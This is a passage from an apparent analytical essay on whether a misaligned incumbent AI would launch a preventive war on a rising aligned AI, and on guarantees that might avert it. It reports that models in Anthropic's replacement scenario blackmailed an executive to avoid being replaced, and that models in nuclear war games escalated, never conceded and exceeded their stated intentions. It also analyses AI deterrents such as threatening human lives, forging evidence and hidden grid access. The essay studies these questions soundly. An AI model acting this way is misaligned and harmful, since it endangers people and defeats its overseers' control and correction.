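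Each student faced a series of partners and then repeated the whole series. In the second series, responders rejected 63% of first offers when the future was long and 51% when it was short. The difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.08, one-sided), and there was no difference in the first series. The second-series difference was much clearer among offers of 70 cents or more, which responders rejected 61% of the time when the future was long and 35% when it was short.

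Many rejections in the short game were consistent with the theory. Proposers offered 63 cents on average in the second series, less than the 73 cents a responder should demand, so refusing often paid better. But responders also turned down some offers they should have accepted. In the long game they made the opposite mistake, accepting 37% of first offers even though fighting was worth more than any offer they could receive.

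Practice seems to have moved the students towards the theory. Tingley checked this with undergraduates in a game theory course, some of whom played before a lecture on repeated games and some after. Those who had heard the lecture were about 9% more likely to reject the first offer, but the estimate is uncertain enough that the lecture may have had no effect. If understanding the game does make people more likely to fight, a capable AI that understood it from the start might follow the theory more closely than the students did.

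McBride and Skaperdas tested a different route to war, in which neither side is in decline. They had 72 students play in pairs for a prize of 100 points per round, and each player spent 30 points a round to stay armed. If both chose to split the prize, they each received 20 points a round. If either chose to fight, the computer picked a winner at random and the fight destroyed 30 points. From the next round on, the winner took all 100 points without spending any on arms, and the loser got nothing.

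If the game was sure to end after one round, splitting was worth 20 points to each player and fighting only 5. If there was a 0.75 chance of another round, splitting was worth 80 points and fighting 155. Fighting was worth more whenever the chance of another round was above one-third. The students chose to fight 27% of the time when that chance was zero, 63% when it was 0.5 and 66% when it was 0.75. One player was enough to start a fight, so only 8% of the pairs stayed at peace when the chance was 0.75.

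| Experiment | Chance of another round | What the theory predicts | How often players chose to fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tingley, second series | 0.3 | Peace, if the first offer is high enough | 51% |
| Tingley, second series | 0.7 | War | 63% |
| McBride and Skaperdas | 0 | Peace | 27% |
| McBride and Skaperdas | 0.5 | War | 63% |
| McBride and Skaperdas | 0.75 | War | 66% |

The result supports Powell's point about the cost of staying armed. The experiment leaves out bargaining, though, because the students could only accept an equal split or fight. It also assumes that a fight does the same damage however heavily the two sides are armed. *The Costs of Conflict* describes a follow-up to an earlier version of the experiment. The follow-up compared this assumption with the more realistic one that better-armed players do more damage. Cooperation is more likely under the second assumption.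 An arms race between two AIs could therefore make both peace costlier and war more destructive, and the net effect depends on which grows faster.

### Whether talking and repeated dealings help

Abbink and colleagues tested more of the theory's conditions in a simpler game with two stages. In each stage, a rising player offers a declining one a share of a prize, and the declining player accepts or fights. A fight in either stage decides who gets the total prize for both stages, and each player pays for fighting. Only the declining player can start a fight, so fear of being attacked can't be the reason to fight.

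As in Powell's model, the rising player can credibly offer at most the whole first prize. If each stage's prize is worth 1, the declining player should therefore fight at the start whenever twice its chance of winning, minus its cost of fighting, is more than 1. An incumbent with a 0.9 chance of winning would attack unless fighting cost it at least 0.8, or two-fifths of the two prizes' combined value.

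The players fought less often when the power shift was smaller or when the rising player could commit in advance to a second-stage offer, but both effects were much weaker than the theory predicts. War almost disappeared when fighting was very expensive and the rising player made a large enough first offer, and it became more common when fighting was cheap.

The players also fought less when they could exchange messages before the game and when they faced the same partner repeatedly. In theory, messages shouldn't help much, because the promises in them aren't binding. But people may keep such promises because they dislike lying, and may believe other people's promises because they expect others to dislike lying too. It is much less clear that a misaligned incumbent would believe a rival's messages, since it can't assume that the rival shares this dislike. Reputation is also less useful if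 one successful strike would permanently end the relationship.

Abbink and colleagues describe another experiment, in which Kimbrough and Sheremeta found in 2013 that payments from one player to another reduced conflict only if they were binding. The best-supported conclusion from the laboratory work is probably that binding arrangements help, and that non-binding ones help only in some settings.

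In *Rationalist Experiments on War*, Quek (2017) separated the effects of Fearon's two main explanations for bargaining failure, commitment problems and private information. Introducing a commitment problem sharply increased conflict in the laboratory. When power was shifting, adding private information made no significant difference. Better information alone might therefore not prevent a war between the incumbent and the challenger.

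These experiments are better evidence about what makes conflict more likely than about how often it would occur. As the theory predicts, conflict was more common when players had a longer future ahead, when the shift in power was larger and when fighting cost less. But players were more peaceful than predicted in some conditions and more aggressive in others. They were also students who stood to lose a few dollars, which makes them poor stand-ins for a government or an AI facing the loss of everything it wants.

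### AI models told that they would be replaced

Researchers have also put AI models in situations where waiting means losing their position. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the AI company Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the model reads that an executive intends to replace it that afternoon and that he is having an affair. It can accept the replacement or use the affair to blackmail him.

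Many of the models blackmailed the executive when they faced both replacement and a conflict between their goal and the company's new direction. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of trials, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Nobody had told the models to protect themselves, and some wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical before going ahead.

In theory, an incumbent whose successor shared its aims would have little to lose by stepping aside. But when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 before its release, the model resorted to blackmail in 84% of trials even when the emails said that its successor shared its values and was more capable. So either these models put some weight on their own continuation, or they were acting out a familiar story about an AI resisting shutdown. An incumbent that also cared about its own survival would be harder to satisfy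 with a share of the future.

The researchers built the scenario so that the model had almost no other way to avoid replacement. Nobody offered it a deal, so the results are weak evidence of whether it would have preferred one. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the trials in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. Anthropic said that it knew of no case of this behaviour in real use.

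Newer models do much better. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, almost never misbehaved in this kind of test. But the model often recognised that a scenario was artificial, and when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. The low rates may therefore reflect both better training and better detection of tests. Even a real improvement would be better evidence about future aligned systems than about the incumbent, which is misaligned by assumption.

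### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) comes closer to a contest between two AIs. Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, both models assessed the situation and forecast the other's next move. Each then announced an intention and separately chose an action, which didn't have to match. The 30 options ran from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. Some games had deadlines. With a small probability, the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that made the move knew it was an accident.

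Payne reports that in every game with one rising and one declining state, the models gave preventive reasons for acting, arguing that they should move before the balance shifted. One model playing the declining power wrote that it could not risk looking weak in front of a rising challenger.

This is weaker support for the theory than it seems, because the scenario text included the line "this opportunity may not come again". Models that repeated it were following their instructions. Claude also called the first turn its decisive moment when it played a rising power against a copy of itself. But in the theory of preventive war, the rising side should wait, since its position will improve without a fight. A model that argues it must act now whichever side it plays is probably responding to the story more than to the shift in power.

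The absence of concessions is more informative. Eight of the options were concessions, from minimal ones to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game. The most accommodating action they took was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of all actions. Bargaining theory relies on the weaker side yielding when its position worsens. Players that never yield would fight wars that Fearon's gradual concessions could avoid. However, every game ended with a winner and a loser, so the models had less reason to settle than two AIs dividing a prize that a war would damage.

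Threats also worked badly. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and only 18% of the time once a model had used tactical nuclear weapons. Claude's actions matched its announced intentions 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but it went further than announced in 70% of its mid-level actions and 60% of its high-level ones. If real systems behaved this way, an arrangement based on threatening sabotage would be less stable than its designers hope, and a challenger's record of keeping small promises would be weak evidence that it would keep large ones.

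The results varied greatly with the players and the setting. In one scenario about defending an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini escalated to strategic nuclear threats. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with deadlines, and its median peak on Payne's escalation scale, which runs up to 1,000, rose from 175 to 900. It reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme action it had chosen.

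Payne suspects that training GPT-5.2 to be harmless made it restrained by default and that the approach of certain defeat overcame this restraint, though he can't fully separate the effect of deadlines from the rest of each scenario. If he is right, peaceful behaviour in ordinary conditions would be weak evidence of how an AI would behave when it expects to lose everything on a known date, such as an incumbent waiting for its rival's new data centres to open.

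Payne also describes earlier studies that support the same conclusion. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers described the situation. Both findings make it risky to use an AI's choices in a war game to predict what it would do with real power.

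### What role-play can show about an entrenched AI

These simulations show that current models can follow the reasoning behind a preventive attack. They can recognise a declining position, predict a rival's moves and conceal their intentions. An incumbent able to hold most of the world's compute would presumably be at least as capable, so a lack of understanding is unlikely to restrain it.

War games played by AI models can't show how strongly an entrenched AI would want to attack. A model in a war game has no compute to lose, keeps nothing if it wins, and has a goal set by a prompt that lasts only as long as the game. An entrenched system would have lasting aims, a long record of dealing with people and detailed information about its rival. It would also know that it could not replay a failed attack. These differences could make it more cautious or more ruthless than a model playing a general,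 and we can't tell which from role-play.

Imitation further complicates the evidence, because a language model that attacks in a simulation may be producing the ending that its training text makes most likely. That text includes histories, strategy textbooks and novels, with many declining powers that strike first and many AIs that resist being switched off. If the model is imitating these stories, the result would depend on which one the prompt suggested, and small changes of wording could reverse it. The behaviour could still be harmful, since a system with real power might act out the same story.

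Researchers could separate these possibilities by having AI models play Tingley's game. The models would see the same neutral text, with no mention of rising powers or closing windows, and only the numbers would change. A player following the theory should reject every first offer when the chance of another round is 0.7 and accept an offer of 73 cents when it is 0.3, while a player following a story should behave much the same in both cases. Letting the models exchange messages or make binding offers would then show whether they treat a promise differently from a guarantee.

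## Guarantees that do not rest on the challenger's word

In laboratory experiments, binding arrangements prevented fighting more reliably than promises did. In the running example, a strike is worth 0.72 to the incumbent, so an arrangement must make waiting worth at least that much. If the incumbent waits, it can take all of this year's income, worth 0.05, so the later years must be worth at least 0.67 to it. Those years carry a weight of 0.95, so it needs a guaranteed floor of about 0.705, meaning a share of each later year's income that it can count on whatever the challenger later wants. Once the challenger's chance of winning reaches 0.6, the balance of power gives the incumbent at most 0.52, and some other arrangement has to supply the remaining 0.185.

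That gap is worth about 3.7 years of world output, and it grows to 0.385 if the challenger can dictate terms after the shift. An incumbent that isn't sure the challenger will rise needs a lower floor. If it puts the chance of a rise at 70%, a floor of about 0.62 after the rise is enough.

A floor of 0.705 leaves the challenger, and the people whose aims it serves, at most 0.295 of the later pots. That is still much better for them than a strike, from which the challenger could expect only 0.08.

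### Payments and protected assets

The challenger could try to pay the incumbent more before the shift but, as we saw, it would have to hand over about four and a half years of world output in a single year. Human backers can't make up the difference, because the pot already includes everything the world produces. Economic growth makes the problem slightly worse. If world output were about to double, this year's pot would be worth 0.026 of the whole future instead of 0.05.

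The challenger and its backers could instead transfer assets that will produce income for decades, such as land, power plants or mineral rights, so that the incumbent wouldn't have to rely on a promise of future income. But a stronger challenger could seize these assets later, so they would have to be somewhere it couldn't reach.

Protecting some of the incumbent's assets would not be enough to prevent an attack. Suppose that nobody could ever take or destroy incumbent assets producing 0.4 of all future income. Peace would then be worth up to 0.73 to the incumbent, more than the 0.72 it could originally expect from a strike. But a strike would now be worth 0.83, because the incumbent would keep the protected assets even if it lost. The two sides would still be in the original contest over the other 0.6, with the same odds and the same damage, so the incumbent would still attack. This holds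 for any protected share short of everything.

The incumbent therefore has to lose the assets if it attacks. Under that condition, a strike is again worth 0.72, and assets producing about 0.39 of future income are enough to prevent one. Someone has to hold the assets, pay their income to the incumbent as long as it does not attack, and refuse to hand the assets over when the stronger challenger demands them.

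### How a rising power can show restraint

The fullest study of how a rising power might reassure its rivals is about states. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They worry that an adversary might otherwise start a preventive war. In their hardest case, the United States is certain to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The challenger would gain such an advantage over the incumbent if a lead in AI proved decisive.

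They compare four ways a state can use costs to make a commitment believable, and add a stronger kind of measure that removes the option of breaking it.

| Method | What the rising side pays | When it reassures the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Nothing if it keeps its word, a penalty if it breaks it | If the penalty exceeds the gain from breaking it |
| Sunk costs | Resources now, whatever it does later | Almost never |
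| Instalment costs | Resources later, whatever it does | Almost never |
| Reducible costs | A deposit now, which it recovers by keeping its word | If the deposit exceeds the gain from breaking it |
| Foreclosure guarantees | The ability to do the threatening thing at all | If the other side can verify it |

Sunk costs fail to signal restraint because an aggressive state gains more than a restrained one from avoiding an early attack, so it will sacrifice at least as much to look harmless. If the challenger destroyed a tenth of its chips as a gesture of goodwill, the incumbent would learn almost nothing about how the challenger would act once it was strong. The gesture would help only by slowing the challenger's growth.

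Patell and Guest doubt that the familiar way of tying hands, a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, would be enough. Voters may not punish leaders for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a state with overwhelming power may no longer need other countries' goodwill. An aligned challenger might care more about its reputation, particularly with people, but they might applaud it for taking resources back from a misaligned system.

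Escrow is their main example of a reducible cost. The challenger gives valuable assets to a third party, which returns them if the challenger keeps its word. To guarantee a floor of 0.705, the challenger would have to stand to lose at least 0.185 of the future, because it would give up that much by not fighting for more. The deposit would therefore have to be worth 3.7 years of world output. If the challenger had a 50% chance of seizing the deposit back by force, it would have to be twice as large.

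Escrow also requires deciding when to return the deposit, because a challenger that got it back on a fixed date could break the deal the next day. Patell and Guest's best solution is a deposit that the challenger can keep using. For example, the United States could put many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. That country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its commitment.

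This works especially well with chips, because the challenger's strength depends on them. After the shift, the challenger has 1.5 times the incumbent's effective compute. If a custodian could destroy about three-fifths of that compute as soon as the challenger broke the deal, the challenger's chance of winning a war would fall from 0.6 to 0.37. It could then expect only 0.295 from fighting, no more than it gets by keeping the deal. Nobody would have to set aside years of world output. But the incumbent would know where the chips were and could try to destroy them itself or gain influence over the custodian.

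An automatic mechanism could replace the custodian. Under what Patell and Guest call automatic degradation, evidence of a first strike would lock or destroy some of the attacker's key assets, for example by cutting the power to its military data centres. They compare it to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which any participant could report a serious breach and United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Between two AIs, the danger is that the incumbent could forge evidence of a breach to trigger the destruction of the challenger's chips, which might be easier and safer than attacking them.

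The measures that the United States could take soon are weaker. Patell and Guest suggest appointing officials with a record of restraint, strengthening Congress's control over the use of force, and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave. They expect no single measure to be enough, though several together might be. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept the stronger mechanisms now, because these would require it to give up some sovereignty. The challenger's human backers might object for the same reason.

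Patell and Guest are more optimistic when rivals are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one and whether it would use that advantage against them. The measures then only need to lower the rivals' estimate of the danger enough to prevent an attack. The incumbent AI may also be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible and whether its rival will get one, but it has less reason to doubt that the rival would want its resources.

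### A limit on the challenger's growth

An agreement could limit how strong the challenger becomes instead of controlling how it uses its strength. With the best possible terms, the incumbent prefers peace if the challenger's chance of winning never exceeds about 0.37. If those odds follow shares of effective compute, the challenger could grow to a little under three-fifths of the incumbent's size, about five times the present ratio. The limit falls to 0.24 if the two sides would split what peace saves. It falls to 0.12 if the challenger would dictate terms, which leaves the challenger almost no room to grow.

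The incumbent might not be able to enforce this limit by threatening to attack. Suppose the challenger is at 0.37 and the incumbent discovers that the challenger is about to rise to 0.6. Attacking is then worth 0.51 to the incumbent, while allowing the rise is worth up to 0.544, so it would allow the rise. Its threat is believable only if the limit is below about 0.32. The incumbent also has to detect the breach in time, so the limit should probably be lower still.

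The challenger would have to prove that it was keeping to the limit, and Patell and Guest explain why this is difficult. The other side has to confirm both that the known systems lack the forbidden abilities and that no hidden systems exist. Ruling out hidden systems may require tracking large amounts of compute throughout a country. Hardware to enforce limits on chip use may take several years to develop. Even a system without dangerous abilities could help with research that led to new weapons. Blocking such research would also block much of the medical and scientific work that people want from an aligned AI.

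A narrower limit would let the challenger grow strong in defence but not in attack. Patell and Guest discuss active shields, an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. These are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. A challenger armed only with them could protect itself but not take what the incumbent already held, so its growth would threaten the incumbent much less.

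Active shields would have to make up most of the challenger's arsenal, and the incumbent would have to be able to check that nobody had removed the restrictions. The shields would also have to detect attacks correctly, even though the challenger might fake an attack on itself to unlock its weapons and the incumbent might hide a real one to keep them locked. A weapon that stops working outside a defined area is harder to fool, because it only has to detect its own location. It is unclear how such restrictions would apply to software, since the same skill at finding security flaws helps both attackers and defenders.

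A limit that expires is little better than none, because the incumbent would keep the deal until just before the limit ended and then attack, as it would before any shift whose date both sides know. To prevent this, the two sides would have to renew the limit well before it ended, and people would have to accept that the aligned system would stay weaker than the incumbent indefinitely.

### A deterrent that the incumbent keeps

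The incumbent could also let the challenger overtake it but keep the ability to make any later war extremely destructive, for instance through hidden access to power grids or the means to wreck the world's chip factories. With the best terms, the incumbent prefers peace if a war after the shift would destroy about 51% of the prize instead of 20%. The deal then doesn't depend on a promise from the challenger. The same is true if the challenger's own aims give it enough reason to avoid war.

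The deterrent makes the challenger less willing to fight, but it also makes fighting worse for the incumbent, which could expect only 0.4 × 0.49, or about 0.20, from a war after the shift. If the challenger could dictate terms, it would offer 0.20 and the incumbent would have to accept, which is less than the 0.32 it would get without the deterrent. A threat to destroy half of everything therefore helps the incumbent only if the challenger believes the incumbent would carry it out even when offered more than 0.20.

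A deterrent aimed at things only the challenger values avoids part of this problem. If the incumbent threatened human lives, its own expected payoff from war would stay at 0.32 while the challenger's fell. Threats against people are therefore the most effective deterrent for the incumbent to keep, and the worst one for human safety.

Under such an arrangement, people would have to live with a misaligned system that could do enormous damage, and they could not safely shut it down or retrain it while the deal lasted. The incumbent could also use the threat of that damage to demand things the deal never mentioned. Accidents are another danger. If there were a 1% chance each year of an accidental use that destroyed half of everything, the expected loss would be about 8% of the value of the future at a discount factor of 0.95, and about 25% at 0.99, which gives more weight to later generations.

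Countries have accepted a similar bargain before. Patell and Guest note that at times during the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of for winning a nuclear war. But both Cold War rivals had vulnerable populations. The incumbent AI has none, so only what the challenger could do to its machines would restrain it.

The deterrent must also keep working as the challenger grows stronger. A much more capable challenger might find the hidden access or build defences against it. An incumbent that expected this would again have reason to attack before the deterrent stopped working.

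### Courts, rights and trade

People who don't trust each other often rely on courts. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider whether legal rights for AIs could make people and misaligned AIs less likely to fight. Salib is a law professor at the University of Houston, and Goldstein is the philosopher whose work on war between AIs and people we discussed earlier.

The argument begins with a game in which people and an AI can each attack the other or leave it alone. Each side gets 3,000 if both refrain and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Attacking is better whatever the other side does, so both attack. Legal penalties don't help much, because an AI that already expects people to shut it down has nothing more to lose.

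Basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted, can help in this game. Suppose they raise the AI's payoff from 0 to 1,500 when it obeys people who exploit it, and leave people with 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to fighting, and people prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone. But the result is fragile, because no transfer would work if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. The AI would need more than 1,000 to obey, and people would need more than 3,000 to exploit it rather than leave it alone.

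These protections also take from one side what they give to the other, so people gain more by cancelling them the more generous they are. Salib and Goldstein add that the problem gets worse when power is shifting. Both objections apply if the challenger and its human backers grant the protections to the incumbent. A right to keep 0.705 of all resources would take more from those granting it than any earlier right has, and the challenger would one day be able to cancel it.

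A contract not to fight wouldn't work either. Salib and Goldstein point out that a court couldn't enforce it, since nobody would be left to sue once one side had destroyed the other. They propose giving AIs the rights companies have to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which would protect ordinary exchanges small enough for courts to handle. In their example, a seller values some goods at 1 and a buyer values them at 6. Without courts, neither will go first for fear of being cheated, and each ends up with 1, whereas with courts they trade and each gets 3.

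Many such trades would make peace more valuable without making war more valuable. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade avoids the danger of preventive war because, unlike protections, it benefits both sides. In the running example, whether trade prevents an attack depends on how much the two sides gain from it. With the best terms for the incumbent, trade would have to raise total output by about 18% every year to prevent an attack. If the two sides split what peace saves, it would have to raise output by about 52%. If the challenger dictated terms, it would keep almost all the later gains from trade, and the incumbent would still attack.

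Gains this large seem more plausible between people and an AI than between two AIs. Salib and Goldstein expect people to go on having useful work to offer even if AIs become better at everything, because AIs would still gain by concentrating on what they do best. But an incumbent that destroyed the challenger could run more copies of itself on the captured chips and replace much of what the challenger had produced. It might not be able to replace the people who run its chip factories and power plants. Trade would then restrain the incumbent mostly because it depended on people, and the restraint would weaken as it automated their work.

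*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes securing AIs' existence directly, by giving them inalienable ownership of their weights, the trained parameters that determine how a model behaves, and of the compute they need to exist. This is far less than 0.705 of all resources, but it might satisfy an incumbent with modest aims. An incumbent that had no use for more than a tenth of all resources would need a floor of only about 0.09. The paper also argues that a superintelligent AI would have reasons to respect such a system even after it became powerful, partly because the system would protect AIs from each other. If there were many AIs, a challenger that seized the incumbent's property would alarm the others, and they might act together against it. That threat could restrain the challenger without a court, but only if the others were strong enough to hurt it.

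*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) proposes combining legal rights for AIs with a way to shut them down through fair procedures. The paper says this depends on people accepting the expense and on AIs accepting limits to their freedom. An entrenched AI would find an off-switch especially hard to accept, because the switch would weaken it immediately in exchange for protections that people might later withdraw.

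Any enforcer must be able to make the stronger challenger lose at least 0.185 of the future, and must be willing to do so on behalf of a misaligned AI. Human courts might be neither strong enough nor willing. An outside enforcer is therefore more useful if it controls something specific, such as the custodian's chips, than if it only has authority to give orders.

### Exchanging power for protection in stages

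Salib and Goldstein think contracts help partly because they break one large gamble into many small exchanges. The two AIs could try trading in stages too. In each stage, the incumbent would release some chips or remove one obstacle to the challenger's training, and the challenger would provide some protection that it couldn't later withdraw. Both would check the result before going further. If one side cheated, the other would lose only what it had given up in that stage.

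Small steps alone don't solve the problem, since a shift spread over ten years can still cause a war. But dividing the shift into stages lets us see when the guarantees become necessary. Suppose the deal gives the incumbent 0.705 and the challenger 0.295. As long as the challenger's chance of winning is below about 0.37, it can expect less than 0.295 from a war, so it has no reason to fight for more. That chance can rise from 0.1 to about 0.37 without any guarantee beyond the deal itself.

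After that, each increase of 0.05 in the challenger's chance of winning raises what it could get from a war by 0.04 of the future, or about 0.8 of a year's output. Before each increase, the challenger would have to put that much more at risk, for example by moving more of its chips to a custodian. The total at risk would have to be about 0.105 of the future when its chance is 0.5, and the full 0.185 when its chance is 0.6.

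The last stage is the hardest. A challenger that cheats earlier loses the benefits of later stages, but once the last stage is complete, it has nothing more to gain from cooperating, so only the collateral restrains it. Staging also works only if the challenger needs something from the incumbent. If the challenger improves through its own research, the incumbent can't slow the process down while it checks that the protections work.

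### How reliable a guarantee has to be

So far we have assumed that a floor of 0.705 is certain. An incumbent might accept a less reliable guarantee if it promised more. Suppose that if the floor fails, the incumbent gets 0.52, the best terms that the balance of power allows. A floor of 0.8 then has to hold with a probability of about 0.66, and a floor of 0.9 with a probability of about 0.49. These probabilities must be higher if a broken deal leaves the incumbent with only 0.32.

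| Promised floor | Probability needed if the fallback is 0.52 | Probability needed if the fallback is 0.32 | Challenger's gain from breaking the deal if the fallback is 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.705 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.185 |
| 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.38 |

A larger promise doesn't need to be as reliable, but it gives the challenger more reason to break it. In the table, a promise that tempts the challenger twice as much needs to be only half as reliable. So a larger promise helps only if doubling the temptation reduces the chance that the challenger keeps its word by less than half. That could happen if the risk came mostly from accidents or faulty equipment. If the risk came from the challenger's own calculation, a larger promise could easily be worse. A larger promise would also leave people with less, since a floor of 0.9 gives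 the challenger only a tenth of the later pots.

Patell and Guest reach an equivalent result when they consider changes in a state's aims. New leaders may not honour what earlier ones intended, and power may change the leaders who hold it. In their model, the other side refrains from attacking only if the chance of such a change is below the loss from fighting now divided by the loss from being exploited later. With a floor of 0.8, peace is worth 0.81 to the incumbent if the promise is kept. Attacking would leave it 0.09 worse off than that, and a broken promise would leave it 0.266 worse off. The chance of a change must therefore be below 0.34, which matches the 0.66 in the table. For a challenger AI, such a change might happen whenever its developers retrained it or replaced it with a new version. This risk would accumulate over the life of the deal, so even a small yearly chance could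 be too much for the incumbent.

Several imperfect safeguards could together be reliable enough. Two that fail independently would each need about a 42% chance of holding to support a floor of 0.8, and three would each need about 30%. But safeguards against a very capable challenger are unlikely to fail independently, because the skill that let it defeat one would probably help it defeat the others.

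### When fighting makes a settlement possible

If every guarantee falls short, the two AIs might still settle after they start fighting. Powell's model treats war as a single gamble that leaves one side with everything. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that most wars don't end this way. Of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, 67 ended without total military victory. If a commitment problem caused a war and both sides later agreed to stop, the fighting must somehow have solved the problem.

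Their model concerns the advantage of surprise, which Powell showed is a kind of power shift. In their example, two equal sides each have 30 units of resources and dispute a prize of 12, for a total of 72. Each battle uses up one unit on each side and has an 18% chance of making one side collapse, which leaves the other with everything. A side that attacks while its opponent holds back cannot collapse in that battle. The two can negotiate before every battle, and each knows everything about the other.

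The two sides fight 12 battles and then make peace, with 48 units left and an equal split giving each side 24. A surprise attack at that point would be worth 23.97, slightly less than keeping the peace. It has an 18% chance of winning the 46 units that would remain, but if it fails, the two sides won't have another chance to settle until they have fought seven battles in all. One battle earlier, 50 units are left and an equal split gives each side 25, but a surprise attack is worth 28.32. It carries little risk then because the two sides would make peace in the next round if it failed.

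The war therefore lasts longer because both sides want peace. Each would be deterred from betrayal if the other could credibly threaten a long war in response, but neither can, because both would rather settle at the next opportunity. Eventually the war destroys so much that an attacker has less to gain from betrayal. By then, each side has less than the 30 units it started with and would have been better off giving up the prize at the start.

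If the incumbent and the challenger fought on the terms in this example, the chance that neither side collapsed in the 12 battles before a settlement would be about 9%. One would usually destroy the other first, and even a negotiated peace would come after a third of everything was gone.

Fighting would help with a growing challenger only if it slowed the challenger's growth. A war that wrecked the challenger's chip supply, for example, might hold its future chance of winning below 0.37, and the survivors could then divide what was left. But Leventoğlu and Slantchev exclude wars in which one side wants to exterminate the other. An incumbent that insisted on permanently disabling its rival would keep fighting however little was left to divide.

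## Ways an AI could bind itself to a promise

A government can rarely prove what it will do in ten years, because its intentions exist only in the minds of its leaders, who may reconsider or leave office. An AI's decisions come from software and trained weights, which are files. In principle, the challenger could show those files to the incumbent, let it test them, and lock them against changes. The challenger could also help build a new system with aims both sides had agreed on. If one of these methods worked, the challenger could guarantee the incumbent's floor without relying on a custodian or a court.

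Whichever method they chose, the incumbent would have to check that the challenger's code does what the challenger claims, that the code it saw is the code that is running, that no unbound copies exist, and that the challenger can't rewrite itself later. The promise is worthless if any of these is false. As we saw, a promised floor of 0.8 has to hold with a probability of about 0.66. If the four conditions were independent, the incumbent would have to be about 90% confident of each one.

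### Programs that read each other's code

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which each player submits a computer program instead of choosing a move. Each program can read the other's text before it acts.

Suppose the incumbent and the challenger must each decide, once and at the same time, whether to attack. Each gets 3 if both refrain and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Salib and Goldstein use, with smaller payoffs. As before, both sides attack, so each gets 1.

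Now suppose that the incumbent and the challenger each submit a program. The incumbent's program compares the challenger's text with its own, attacks if the two differ, and otherwise refrains.

| Challenger's program | Challenger's action | Incumbent's action | Challenger gets | Incumbent gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the incumbent's | Refrains | Refrains | 3 | 3 |
| Always attack | Attacks | Attacks | 1 | 1 |
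| Always refrain | Refrains | Attacks | 0 | 5 |

If either the incumbent or the challenger submits this program, the other does best by submitting it too. Neither can gain by switching, so Tennenholtz calls the pair a program equilibrium.

He also proves, much more generally, that programs of this kind can support any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if the others did their best to hold it down. In the running example, the incumbent can secure 0.72 by striking now and the challenger can secure 0.08. Every division in the original bargaining range is therefore possible again, including the permanent split of 0.85 and 0.15. That split failed before because the challenger couldn't promise to honour it, but it can work now because the program the challenger submits today includes its later decisions.

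This assumes that a computer runs the programs exactly as submitted and that nobody can withdraw them. Two AIs without a shared, trusted computer would have to create those conditions themselves.

Comparing texts is also fragile, because two programs that behaved identically but differed by a single character would attack each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) instead studies programs that try to prove how the other will behave. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) analyses one such program, which attacks unless it finds a proof, below a fixed length, that its opponent will refrain. No opponent can exploit it, because it refrains only when it has proved that the other side will too.

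The outcome is less obvious when two copies of this program meet, because each is searching for a proof that the other will refrain. Critch and colleagues showed that both refrain if they can search for long enough. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If a system of rules can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs refrain. A proof of it would make both refrain, so the condition holds and the proof exists for both to find.

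Oesterheld (2018) proposes a simpler alternative in *Robust program equilibrium*. His program refrains with a small probability, and otherwise simulates what its opponent would do against it and does the same. Two copies would always refrain, because the chain of copies simulating each other eventually reaches one that refrains outright. If the small probability is 0.05, an opponent that always attacked would find the program refraining only 5% of the time and get 1.2 on average, much less than the 3 it would get from mutual restraint.

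### How language models play these games

Until recently, people had to write the programs for these games by hand. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could read and write them. They asked models to predict, from the code alone, whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the programs' names and comments, and 84% when they scrambled nearly every name in the code. Models did worse on programs that made random choices.

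The researchers then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other over ten rounds, and rewrite them after seeing the opponent's previous program. They told some copies to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving anyone, and others to deceive where it helped. Only the last group often wrote programs designed to mislead a reader, and they did not score much higher than their opponents.

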